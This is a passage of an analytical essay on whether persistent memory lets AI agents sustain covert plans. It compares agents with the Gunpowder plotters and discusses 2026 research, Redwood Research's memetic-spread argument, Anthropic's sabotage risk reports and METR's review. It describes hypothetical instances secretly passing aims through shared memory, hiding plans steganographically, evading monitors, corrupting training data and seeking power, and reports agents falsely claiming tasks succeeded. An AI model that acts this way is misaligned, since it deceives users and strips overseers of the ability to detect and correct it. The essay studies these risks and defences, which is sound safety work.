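Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an agent needs to find which port the test database uses, and the embedding of that question is (3, 4). One stored note gives the port as 5432 and has the embedding (4, 3). Its score is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Another note gives the office's opening hours and has the embedding (4, −3), so its score is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. The program puts the port note into the context and leaves the other in the store.

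Now suppose the database moves to port 5433 and the agent adds a note saying so. The new note differs from the old one by a single digit, so both score about 0.96. The formula ignores time and can't show which is current. Having each new note replace any older one that closely resembles it wouldn't solve this, because a similarity score can't reliably distinguish a correction from a repetition. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that, by the usual measure, a note that contradicts an old one resembles it more than a note that repeats its content. It proposes storing each fact as a subject, a relation and a value ("test database", "uses port", "5432") and retiring the old value when a different one arrives for the same subject and relation.

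The idea that a model could manage such a store itself goes back to MemGPT. Packer and colleagues borrowed it from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and a database serves as the disk. The model moves text between them through function calls, and ChatGPT's "bio" tool is a simple example of such a call.

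MemGPT's context has three parts: fixed instructions, a block of working notes that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the program inserts a warning so the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages, typically half a window's worth, and works them into a running summary. The original messages remain in a database that the model can search.

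To test this, the researchers took records of people chatting over five sessions and asked questions that could be answered only from those conversations. In these 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT. Much of the difference probably arose because MemGPT could search the full conversations. The version of Codex that searches its earlier context windows works on much the same principle.

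### What memory does for an agent's results

An agent might write notes and then make little use of them. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests for this with agents that had practised keeping notes in files. The researchers stopped each run just after the scaffold first replaced the context, then continued it separately with the notes intact, with the notes erased, and with notes from a different task. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and by 29.4 points in a simulated shop. Notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points. So the agents depended on what their notes contained, although they could often finish without them.

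Its sequel, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), counts how often a small model wrote and reread notes after such training. The model wrote notes 5.2 times per run, up from 1.7 before training, and reread 329 of its 337 notes after exactly one replacement of the context. Developers can therefore train the habit of keeping notes into a model's weights, though the contents of the notes are stored outside them.

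Notes from an earlier session can make an even bigger difference. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) designed tasks that an agent could complete only if it had a fact from a previous session, such as a partial refund it had agreed with a customer. On the easiest tasks, every type of memory raised the success rate from zero to at least 55%, and some raised it to 100%.

The results varied more when a fact had changed between sessions. Retrieval by embeddings succeeded in 30% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, because it returned old and new values together. Memories that replaced the old value did better, at 70% to 100%. One of these was a plain summary that a model rewrote after each session. Such rewriting erases error messages in the *AMBER* experiments, but here it helped by erasing values that no longer applied.

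Giving the agent the full transcript of all earlier sessions also worked well for changed facts. But it was expensive, and in one set of customer-service tasks that required several facts at once, the success rate fell to 60%, even though every fact was in the context. In another set of runs, retrieval supplied the correct, updated value 55 times and the agent acted on it 30 times. Those runs used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, and the scoring missed some cases where the agent used the value in a different format. A smaller check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found the same general pattern of trouble with changed facts.

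### When memory is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when outdated notes would leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Let ξ be the probability that the memory supplies an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from everything in the memory that is still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

ξ × η > b

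If outdated notes turn up 80% of the time and the agent follows them 60% of those times, it makes an extra mistake in 48% of cases. The notes that are still correct would have to improve its success rate by more than that to make up for these mistakes.

In their main simulation, the tool that worked for a given task changed partway through. After a full reversal, an agent with a memory that only added entries succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for one whose memory withdrew entries once enough evidence contradicted them. A fixed program made the choices in the simulation, so the result doesn't show that a language model would behave in the same way. The researchers also ran one test with a language model, in which accuracy was 58.3% with the add-only memory and 89.0% when the system withdrew outdated facts. They did not test the model without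 a memory.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on real models. In one of its tests, an agent schedules a meeting through a calendar service and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" without announcing the change. For the next meeting, the agent receives a description of the service that includes the new name, but often writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so the meeting is created without participants. The agent still tells the user that the meeting is arranged.

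The researchers ran six models through changes of this kind. When the service's documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with still-valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Complete documentation let the inexperienced agents succeed almost every time, but the agents with outdated experience still failed at most tasks. These agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. More experience lowered the success rate on later tasks, from 46% after one earlier task of the same kind to 26% after ten.

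Those results are for experience that was still in the conversation, where outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 points compared with valid experience. When agents stored the experience in notes files, searchable notes or skills instead, the drop was 20 to 30 points. The tasks in this part of the study also required other information from the earlier session, so agents with no memory nearly always failed. Agents with outdated notes lost much of the benefit of memory but still did better than agents with no notes.

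Memory can also stay useful when an agent's environment changes. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tests agents on a series of questions about business data whose structure changes partway through. By the end, agents with ordinary memory had a reward score of 0.500, compared with 0.215 for agents without memory. A third group scored 0.565 with the help of a separate process that checked stored notes against the live system. The agents in *Experience Rot* had no such process and rarely checked for themselves.

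### The five uses of memory to a plotter

All these experiments involve ordinary tasks and memory that people built to support those tasks. None tests an agent that hides its goals, but they give some idea of how well the same mechanisms would serve the five purposes for which Catesby and his friends relied on memory.

A record of progress is the easiest part of a plotter's continuity to supply. Summaries and notes files exist mainly to provide one, and developers now train models to keep them. If Guy Fawkes had woken each morning without his memories, he could have learned from such a file that 20 barrels of gunpowder were in place and 16 were still to come.

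A file that loads at the start of every session can also preserve an intention, if someone has written it down. The model will receive the words every time but may not act on them. When Xu and colleagues used the system prompt to tell agents to check the documentation, the agents did so in 98% of their first tasks but in 4% of the later ones, where they had their own earlier success to copy. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes mistook a user's comment during a task for a new goal and lost the original request, and that Astra is better at this. For now, an agent is probably more likely to keep its goal if people keep repeating it, but the people around a covert plot would have no reason to do that.

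A consistent cover story depends on exact details, such as what "John Johnson" had told the searchers about his employer. While the whole conversation fits in the context window, the best current models can find such details with almost no errors. After compaction they may have only the gist, which makes a liar easy to catch. Searchable records would restore the exact words, but only if the agent looked them up before it answered.

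Judgments about whom to trust are harder, because they change. If an agent had one note calling Tresham reliable and a later one calling him a suspect, a similarity search might well return both. A memory that replaces old entries would handle this better, though these studies tested that with refund amounts and software settings, not judgments about people.

Learning from failure is the least dependable of the five. Compaction tends to remove the reasons why something failed, and an agent may reuse a method that has stopped working. The gunpowder plotters found that some of their powder had spoiled and replaced it. An agent like those in *Experience Rot* might have reported, without checking, that the powder was still good because it was good when stored. In the paper's experiments, agents that made the outdated request but then checked what the service had stored corrected the mistake in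 94 of 97 runs. When the documentation was incomplete, instructing agents to make this check raised the success rate from 23% to 69%, but it took more than three times as many model calls as an agent with valid experience needed.

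## The view that memory removes the difference from human plotters

Seth Herd and Alex Mallen supply most of the case that stored memory makes the human examples relevant again, although neither writes about courtiers or conspirators. They worry that a system could be safe when its developer releases it and later acquire dangerous aims through what it remembers.

### How a new belief can change what a system does

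Herd thinks useful agents will have to learn on the job, partly because of cost. Reasoning through a hard problem takes a lot of computing time. If the model then forgets the solution, the company has to pay for the same reasoning when the problem comes up again, and the model may not find the answer the second time. So companies will want agents to store their conclusions.

Most such conclusions are harmless, like Herd's example of which folder an office uses for its reports. But some beliefs change how people apply values they already had. Herd mentions a child who becomes a vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals. The child probably cared about animals all along, and the new fact changed what that care required. Another child discovers that lying is a good way to get what she wants. She still wants the same things but goes about getting them differently.

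His main example for AI concerns the word "people". Suppose a company has trained an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on something else, the agent concludes that "people" properly includes some AI systems, and it stores this conclusion. Its weights have not changed, and it still treats people as it was trained to. But if its operator asks it to erase another agent's memory, it may regard this as harming someone. It might refuse, or agree and secretly keep a copy.

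Herd would like to prevent this kind of learning but doubts that anyone can separate it neatly from the learning that makes an agent useful. For example, an agent that handles complaints has to learn whose interests to consider, which is already close to a question of values.

Herd also expects an agent that reflects on its values, and remembers the results, to make them more consistent over time, a process he calls "value crystallization". The values could become so settled that further reflection would not change them, which is roughly the firmness of purpose that a long plot requires. He says the outcome is hard to predict and might depend on the order in which the agent learned things, and he doesn't claim that the settled values would be bad. When a commenter called a version of this process the core mechanism of doom, Herd replied that he did not think doom was inevitable.

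### How a rare aim could spread

Mallen works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that might work against their developers. Redwood's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which Mallen posted in May 2025, describes a more specific danger. "Memetic" comes from "meme", which originally meant an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another.

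In Mallen's example, an AI system working inside an AI company occasionally comes to dislike how the company treats AI systems. Usually the instance does little about it. It might replace some of the meaningless filler in a model's input with something more pleasant before the session ends. Once in a while, an instance writes a prominent note in a shared memory that humans can't read, so that later instances will care too. It does this secretly because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over many sessions, the concern could grow strong enough to lead instances to try to take power over the company, for instance by corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen adds that the original complaint might be justified.

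The memory in this example is unreadable, but the argument also applies to plain text, shared program code and workplace chat. It requires only that information last across many tasks and reach many instances, so a coding agent's summary of its current job would not be enough.

The central claim is that some aims are much likelier than others to be passed on. Step by step, the reasoning is as follows.

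1. A model runs in an enormous number of sessions, and different inputs will sometimes lead instances to adopt unusual aims.
2. Most aims give an instance no reason to influence later ones. An instance that wants only to finish a spreadsheet has nothing left to want once the spreadsheet is done.
3. An aim that concerns the distant future is different. The instance will soon end, so its best chance of success is to get later instances to work towards the same thing.
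4. An instance with such an aim is therefore more likely to write it down, and any later instance that adopts the aim has the same reason to write it down again.
5. After many rounds, aims of this kind will be more common in the memory than they were among the instances that first wrote to it.
6. Many of these aims are dangerous, because gaining influence helps with almost any long-term goal.

In December 2025 Redwood Research made the point more generally. If a capable system wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it would try to keep its influence, since influence leads to more paperclips. An observer can predict this without knowing how the system would try to keep its influence.

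Mallen gives no formula, but the reasoning resembles that for an epidemic. Let w be the probability that an instance with the aim writes it down, r the number of later sessions that read the note, and a the probability that a reader adopts the aim. Each instance with the aim then produces on average

R = w × r × a

new ones. The aim spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

R is the average number of new instances that adopt an aim from each instance that has it. Suppose 50 sessions read each note and one reader in ten adopts the aim it finds there. If instances write an aim down 1% of the time, R is 0.01 × 50 × 0.1, or 0.05, and the aim disappears almost at once. If they write it down 90% of the time, R is 4.5, and one instance with the aim leads to about 1,845 in the fifth round. These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If only one reader in a hundred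 adopts the aim in the second case, R falls to 0.45 and the aim dies out.

The number of AI instances that could read a stored aim depends on the product. An aim stored in one ChatGPT user's memories could not spread to other accounts, but if a company gives hundreds of agents one shared memory, all of them could read an aim stored there.

### Why a test before release could miss it

AI companies test a model for dangerous tendencies before they release it, but the tests might miss a tendency because it is rare. If the aim arises in one session out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it. Ten million sessions after release would produce about a hundred cases, and in any of them the model could leave a note.

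The aim might also arise only in circumstances that tests do not reproduce. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen's May 2026 sequel, suggests that a system might consider an ambitious strategy only when it has an ambitious real task and clearly has the means to affect the world.

Memory also makes testing harder. Testers can give a model an invented memory as large as a real one, but a real memory builds up over a long chain of sessions, and in each one the model reads what is left from earlier sessions and decides what to keep. Mallen doubts that a test could imitate this process, which is what would favour the dangerous aims.

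The usual worry about scheming is that a model already has a hidden aim during the tests and has to fool the testers. Mallen's system has no such aim to hide during the tests, so it could become dangerous with less skill at deception. It resembles the Gunpowder Plot as a whole, which began with one man and grew because he recruited others, more than it resembles a courtier who bides his time for years. Later instances would join in much the same way, after reading a note in a shared memory.

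### Four premises and the objections to them

Combined, the two arguments rest on four premises:

1. Companies will give AI systems memory because it pays.
2. That memory will carry beliefs and aims as well as facts.
3. Later instances will adopt what earlier ones wrote.
4. The result can be as steady as an intention that a person has held for years.

If all four are true, forgetting is no longer a reason to ignore the comparison with Catesby. Whether a given system has any misaligned aim is still a separate question.

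The benefits of memory were less obvious in 2025 than they are now. Commenting under Herd's essay about a month after ChatGPT began drawing on past chats, Gwern wrote that he had seen no clear, large benefit from it, and some drawbacks. The experiments with outdated notes also show that a bad memory can be worse than none. But Gwern was writing about a chatbot that knew its user's tastes, and Herd's argument is mainly about agents that learn how to do a job. Harvey, a company whose agents do legal work, reported that its completion rates rose about sixfold once the agents could remember things such as workarounds for problems with particular file types. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which advertises the memory feature Harvey used. Still, companies have plainly decided that memory is worth having. OpenAI describes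 its own system as serving hundreds of millions of users over periods of years.

It is harder to show that memory will carry aims from one session to the next. The notes that agents keep today are mostly routine. Anthropic lists four kinds that Claude Code writes for itself: facts about the user, corrections and approvals, the state of a project, and where to find outside information. None of these is meant for Claude's own aims. Herd would answer that no such category is needed, because other notes can convey aims. A project note might say that the team has decided to finish a migration by June no matter what, and a later session will treat that as a goal. In his example of the word "people", too, the stored item looks like a fact. This answer is persuasive for beliefs that change how an agent behaves and for aims that users supply, but less so for Mallen's scenario, in which an instance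 has to form an aim nobody gave it and then decide to record it.

Even then, an instance may read about an aim without adopting it. Claude doesn't always follow even its users' own instruction files, and a note urging later instances to gain power over the company would mostly reach instances that had never had such an idea and whose training disposes them to refuse. Some might report it to a human. This is probably the best objection to the view, because it gives reason to think a is low, and if a is low enough, the aim won't spread however much instances write.

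Mallen takes up a related doubt in the 2026 post, that current models see only their current input and so have nowhere to keep an aim. Redwood Research replies that changing the input may be enough to change the model's behaviour broadly. On this account, statelessness gives little protection and may make things worse. A person who finds a strange entry in his diary can compare it with what he remembers believing, but a new instance can compare its notes only with what training put in its weights. It also shares those weights with the instance that wrote the notes, so reasoning that persuaded one has a fair chance of persuading the other. That estimate is still a guess, though experiments have begun to measure the chance.

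The selection argument itself casts doubt on the remaining premise, that the result could be as steady as a human intention. Memory systems tend to keep what helps with the next task and drop the rest. A plan that takes two years to work would take up space without helping in the meantime, so memories are likely to fill up with shortcuts and bad habits before long-term ambitions. If training, which applies far stronger pressure, has not already produced a power-seeking model, a few rounds of note-taking seem unlikely to.

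A reasonable reply is that work continues after release in a way it does not in training. The results of a training exercise usually vanish when it ends, so an instance has little reason to care about what comes next. An agent on a real project leaves work that later instances take up, so thinking about the long term is a natural part of its job. An instance that wanted its aim to survive could also write it into an otherwise useful note. Redwood Research calls long-term goals "sticky" because whoever holds one has a motive to maintain it.

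However, a system with a motive to maintain an aim may still fail to maintain it. Catesby could keep his intention without writing it down or persuading himself of it again each morning, whereas an aim in a memory store lasts only if it survives every rewriting and every new reader adopts it. Herd's crystallization might make that easier, but he presents it as a possibility and offers no evidence that it has happened. So this premise is plausible only as a claim about what is possible.

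### What has changed since 2025

Both writers acknowledged that they had little evidence. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent with the kind of long-term memory that concerned him. Developers chose what their agents learned, and he thought the agents were not yet competent enough to choose for themselves.

Later products have made that concession out of date. Anthropic says that Claude Code now writes its own notes by default in sessions on the user's own computer, and that Claude decides what is worth remembering. In May 2026 the company announced that agents built with its Managed Agents service could "dream", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes as going over recent events to find memories worth keeping. OpenAI uses the same name for its own background process, but Anthropic's version covers the work of several agents. It looks for recurring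 mistakes and for methods the agents have converged on, then revises their memory. According to Anthropic, developers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically. The process has an ordinary commercial purpose, but it can also spread one agent's conclusions to many others.

Mallen's concession has held up better. In 2025 Redwood Research called the risk speculative, said there were no clear examples and admitted that it was unclear what kind of memory the aims would spread through. The 2026 post gives an example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, but that was a character trait spreading openly through public posts. Mallen now considers spread after release the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers, but thought it quite unlikely with the models of May 2026 because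 they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not worrying much about it in its risk report on Claude Mythos, one of its 2026 models. Redwood Research largely agreed but expected the reason to stop applying soon.

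## The view that written memory can be checked as a mind cannot

Other people accept that AI systems now have continuity but find it reassuring that this continuity is stored in files, which an operator can examine in a way that nobody could examine Catesby's intentions.

Suppose the agent that was moving an online shop to a new payment provider has an instruction in its notes for later sessions to keep a spare copy of the customers' card details. The operator can read that instruction and, if the company saves old versions of the file, compare them to find the session that added it. The operator can also copy the notes to a test machine, start the agent from them a hundred times and count how often it copies the card details, then delete the instruction and repeat the test. No one could have tested Francis Tresham this way to find out how likely he was to betray the plot.

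Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an older and broader argument of this kind, that people can examine and alter AI systems in ways they cannot examine and alter human brains. Their argument applies better to a notes file than to a model's weights. Engineers can copy and change the weights, but they can't learn a model's goals by reading billions of numbers, whereas anyone who can read English can read the notes. However, the notes are only part of what determines behaviour, so an operator who finds nothing wrong in them has learned little about how the model would act in an unusual situation.

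### Why a plan would have to appear in plain text

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the most developed official version of the case. It assesses whether the company's own models could contribute to a catastrophe, including by sabotage, such as tampering with safety research or hiding weaknesses in important code. The assessment centres on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model Anthropic's staff used most.

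A model carrying out a complex plan over many contexts can either work the plan out again each time or pass it on in writing. Current models do most of their hard reasoning in text before they answer, and a monitor can read that text. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at reasoning without visible text to keep reinventing a complex sabotage plan unnoticed. To pass the plan on secretly, the model would have to hide it inside innocent-looking writing, a technique called steganography. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to manage this for complex plans, even between parts of one session that uses memory or compaction, but admitted it had no direct evidence that the model's ordinary output was free of coded content.

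If both secret routes are closed, the plan has to travel in plain text. From there the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Something unusual in a Claude Code session leads the model to adopt a misaligned aim. Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment, because the aim appears only in certain circumstances.
2. That session is very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe before its context window runs out, so it has to enlist other sessions.
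3. It can reach them by editing shared code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something on social media. These are all plain-text channels, and either automatic monitors or employees watch them.
4. If a large piece of such text reaches hundreds of instances within a few days, at least one human operator will probably come across it.
5. Most routes to a catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people would probably be able to stop the spread in time.

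Anthropic adds that the first attempt to pass on a plan might fail, or might make other instances behave so erratically that people notice.

If the memory is plain text, an aim can't spread widely without people being able to read it, which is a serious difficulty for Mallen's worry about spreading aims. The aims that instances are most eager to pass on also leave the most copies for someone to find. In the fifth round of the earlier invented example, each of the 1,845 or so instances had read a note that a person might also have read. Mallen's own example avoids this difficulty only because humans can't read the shared memory.

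### What Anthropic's monitoring covers

The strength of the argument depends on how much anyone reads. Anthropic reports that, inside the company, an automatic monitor based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked at least 10% of the prompts that most users sent to Claude Code. It checked them afterwards, so it could report problems but not prevent them. A person had to review all code before it entered the shared codebase, and Claude reviewed it as well. Employees also reported behaviour that surprised them.

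The same document lists several weaknesses. The automatic monitors did not cover every place where staff used the models. Anthropic had tested parts of the monitoring but never the whole system together. It had made only a modest effort to learn how reliably employees report bad behaviour, and it wasn't confident that it would hear about every important kind of it.

Anthropic also considered a human attacker who plants instructions in a model's training data. The attacker could supply the detailed plan that the model would struggle to devise, including how its instances should coordinate. Anthropic wasn't sure how much this would help, since the model would still have to adapt the plan to events the attacker hadn't foreseen.

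Some misbehaviour needs no plan. For example, a model could quietly put less effort into safety research whenever possible, without passing any information to its successors. Anthropic says this part of its case does not directly address such simple, scattered actions.

The biggest limitation for stored memory is that the monitoring applies inside Anthropic. The company had no monitoring for sabotage among its outside customers and relied on users and researchers to report problems voluntarily. Yet most agents' notes are on those customers' computers. A business that gives two hundred agents a shared memory benefits from the text being readable only if someone there reads it.

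### The chance of catching a note

Anthropic gives no figure for the chance of catching a spreading plan, but a simple formula shows what it depends on. Let q be the share of items that someone or something reviews, and r the share of reviewed problem items that the reviewer recognises as a problem. A single copy of a dangerous note is then caught with probability qr and escapes with probability 1 − qr. If n copies exist and each has an independent chance of escaping, all of them escape with probability (1 − qr)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

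P = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

The table uses 10% as the lower rate of review, in line with Anthropic's minimum for most users. The recognition rates are invented.

| Share reviewed (q) | Share recognised (r) | One copy | 50 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

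Even a rather poor monitor does well against a widespread plan. If it reviews 10% of items and recognises 10% of those, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one copy when 299 are involved, so Anthropic's "hundreds of instances" is about the right scale. If it recognises every item it reviews, 29 copies are enough.

Finding one copy of a note also helps an operator more than arresting Guy Fawkes helped the authorities, because the operator can then search the whole store for the same words in seconds. Anthropic expects that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could be enough to make it remove a model from important work, alter it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

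When there is only one note and only one successor reads it, the chance of catching the note is at most 10% at Anthropic's minimum rate of review, and 1% if recognition is weak. Reviewing everything would raise the chance to r, so catching the note would depend entirely on whether the reviewer understood it.

The odds of detection are somewhat better than this for two reasons. First, Anthropic samples prompts, and a note that loads at the start of a session stays in the context through many of them. If a session has 20 prompts and the monitor picks each with a 10% chance, it will see the note at least once 88% of the time, though it might not recognise the note for what it is. Second, a plot that needs fresh notes is more likely to be caught the longer it runs. If one session a day writes a new note for the next, a plot lasting eighteen months produces about 540 notes. Even at the weak setting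 of 10% and 10%, the chance of catching at least one is 99.6%.

Those figures assume that each review is independent, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If one automatic monitor reads the same wording fifty times, it will probably reach the same verdict every time. In the extreme case it either recognises the note always or never, and the formula becomes

P = r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

With q and r both at 10%, fifty copies now give a chance of about 10% instead of 39%, and more copies would hardly raise it. The real figure is probably between the two, because successive instances would reword a note and human readers don't all miss the same things. A company could move it closer to 39% by using several different kinds of reviewer.

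### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, raised a related problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a standalone document almost identical to the sabotage part of the February report. METR pointed out that if a piece of text can turn one instance of Claude against its operators, it might also work on the monitors, which are themselves language models. In that case, r would drop for the notes that matter most, and for all copies at once.

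METR classed this as a minor issue. That seems a little generous, since Anthropic's monitor was the immediate predecessor of the model it monitored. Employees who come across a strange note would not share the monitor's weakness, however. METR recommended that Anthropic raise coverage of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%, attack its own monitoring to see what got through, and use several different language models for important reviews.

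METR had raised two more objections to the passage about spread after first reading the argument in a version from 11 February. It wrote that the reasoning held for use inside Anthropic, but that misalignment might spread among outside users and then reach internal use. It also wanted Anthropic to separate the claim that people would catch a large spread from the claim that an uncaught one would not be catastrophic. METR dropped both objections after Anthropic revised the document in early March.

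The more serious criticisms concern the steps before the plain-text channels. METR found that Anthropic had not directly measured how well Opus 4.6 could reason out of sight when given every encouragement to do so. METR's own preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5, with its visible reasoning switched off, could sometimes evade a monitor, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6. A model that can do this on short tasks may still be unable to reconstruct a long plan in every session, in which case it has to keep the plan in writing. Nobody had measured the gap between these two abilities.

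METR also doubted the evidence that one session could not do much harm alone. Anthropic relies on that claim for the case of a single note, which monitoring would probably miss. The main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers when Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

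METR still agreed with the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but according to METR, the company's only change was to make the wording of one minor point less revealing.

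### How the argument changed by August 2026

Anthropic's next assessment, the spring 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section with the same title as February's, on limits to the spread of complex plans and context-dependent misalignment. In May, Redwood Research said this was the only risk report from an AI company to explicitly discuss the danger of misalignment spreading after release. Redwood expects the danger to grow because models are getting better at finding ways around security measures, and companies may give them access to more internal information and give them memory stored as numbers instead of sentences.

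A further report followed on 14 August. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), a LessWrong post summarising the report, Anthropic now argues that a misaligned model would probably have to attempt harm more than once, that many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would detect at least one and could then limit the harm. This argument has the same form as the detection formula, with n as the number of attempts instead of copies. The post does not mention February's passage about plans spreading between instances, but the 186-page report may still include it.

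The newer argument also applies to a model that acts repeatedly without leaving any notes. It is still limited to use inside Anthropic and to harm that people could reverse, and it depends on a separate claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to undermine oversight on purpose). *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* calls that claim the most important in the report, because much of the rest treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none.

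Anthropic's overall confidence did fall. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It cited the August report and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

One of those disclosures is a problem for anyone who relies on readable records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) recalls an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own records. thezvi also doubts that a dangerous form of misalignment would look different from the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. In the formula,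 r could be low even when a monitor flags the right transcript, because the person who reads it may mistake it for one of those milder kinds.

Coverage can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons. Those filters do a different job from the sabotage monitors, but the gap shows that q can be zero for a whole class of conversations while a company believes its safeguards are running.

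The written record still had some value in the case of the hacked websites, because the transcripts still existed when Anthropic finally looked. A search months later might expose a plot as slow as Catesby's in time, but it would be too late for one that becomes irreversible within a few days, about as long as Anthropic's February argument allows for someone to notice.

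## The view that memory is not what decides the matter

Two groups think the argument from statelessness was about the wrong thing, for opposite reasons. One concludes that memory has added little danger, because it doubts that a file of notes can turn a series of short sessions into an agent that wants something for eighteen months. The other thinks a model without memory was never much safer than one with notes, because the weights can hold everything a betrayal requires.

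### What an intention does

The argument that notes are not enough starts from what it is to intend something. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide each thing as it comes up. He answers that deciding takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and that people have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

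On Bratman's account, an intention has several functions. If he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, he has to work out how to get to the airport. His plan to meet a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he must choose between a cab and the bus. When the time comes, the intention will normally lead him to act. Until then, he tends not to reconsider it, since there would be little point in settling the question if he reopened it every hour.

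Bratman treats this resistance as part of what an intention is. He thinks the philosopher Donald Davidson missed it when he compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows now. Suppose a woman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might prefer the concert if she started from scratch, but deciding again takes time and effort, so it can be reasonable for her just to go in. Usually, out of habit, she won't even ask herself whether to reconsider.

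Suppose a new instance finds "finish the plan" in its notes. It will probably look for the remaining steps, avoid steps that would get in the way, and start work, as an employee would after receiving an order. The instance should differ from Catesby when something calls the plan into question. Catesby had decided on his plan himself and had arranged much of his life around it. The instance has made no such decision, so if the note conflicts with its training, it has no reason to continue beyond the note itself.

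This is a good but not conclusive reason to call the note an instruction. If most resistance to reconsideration is habit, an agent that treats whatever it finds in its notes as settled has roughly the right kind of habit. Developers can also build the resistance into the scaffold. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a chat system that stores messages it plans to send later and the points at which it may reconsider them. It draws on Bratman and on *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which sets out formal conditions under which an artificial agent may drop a goal. A plan in such a system could be steadier than most human intentions, but its steadiness would depend on a program that people can change.

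Bratman argues in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) that stable plans matter partly because an agent uses them to govern itself over time. An instance that follows its predecessor's note is governing itself only if the two are in some sense one agent; otherwise, it is taking direction from another agent.

### Otto's notebook and the notes file

The best-known argument that written notes can belong to a mind comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he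 opened the notebook, because the entry played the same role for him as memory did for Inga. They then imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. On their view, the twin believes the museum is on 51st Street, and his belief is partly outside his head because only the notebooks differ.

If that is right, an agent's notes file could be part of its memory. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, and a notes file has some of them.

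First, the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. A CLAUDE.md file meets this condition better than the notebook does because it loads automatically, while documents that the agent has to choose to open meet it less well.

The information must also be available without difficulty. A short file in the context easily meets this condition, but a store of several thousand notes may not, since a search can return an old port number along with the new one.

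Otto also endorses what he finds automatically. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark explains that the information should be trusted about as much as a clear memory and should not usually face critical scrutiny. A notes file meets this condition for build commands and field names, since agents often follow even outdated notes without checking them. But a plot would need notes containing instructions that the model's training disposes it to refuse, and the model is less likely to accept those automatically.

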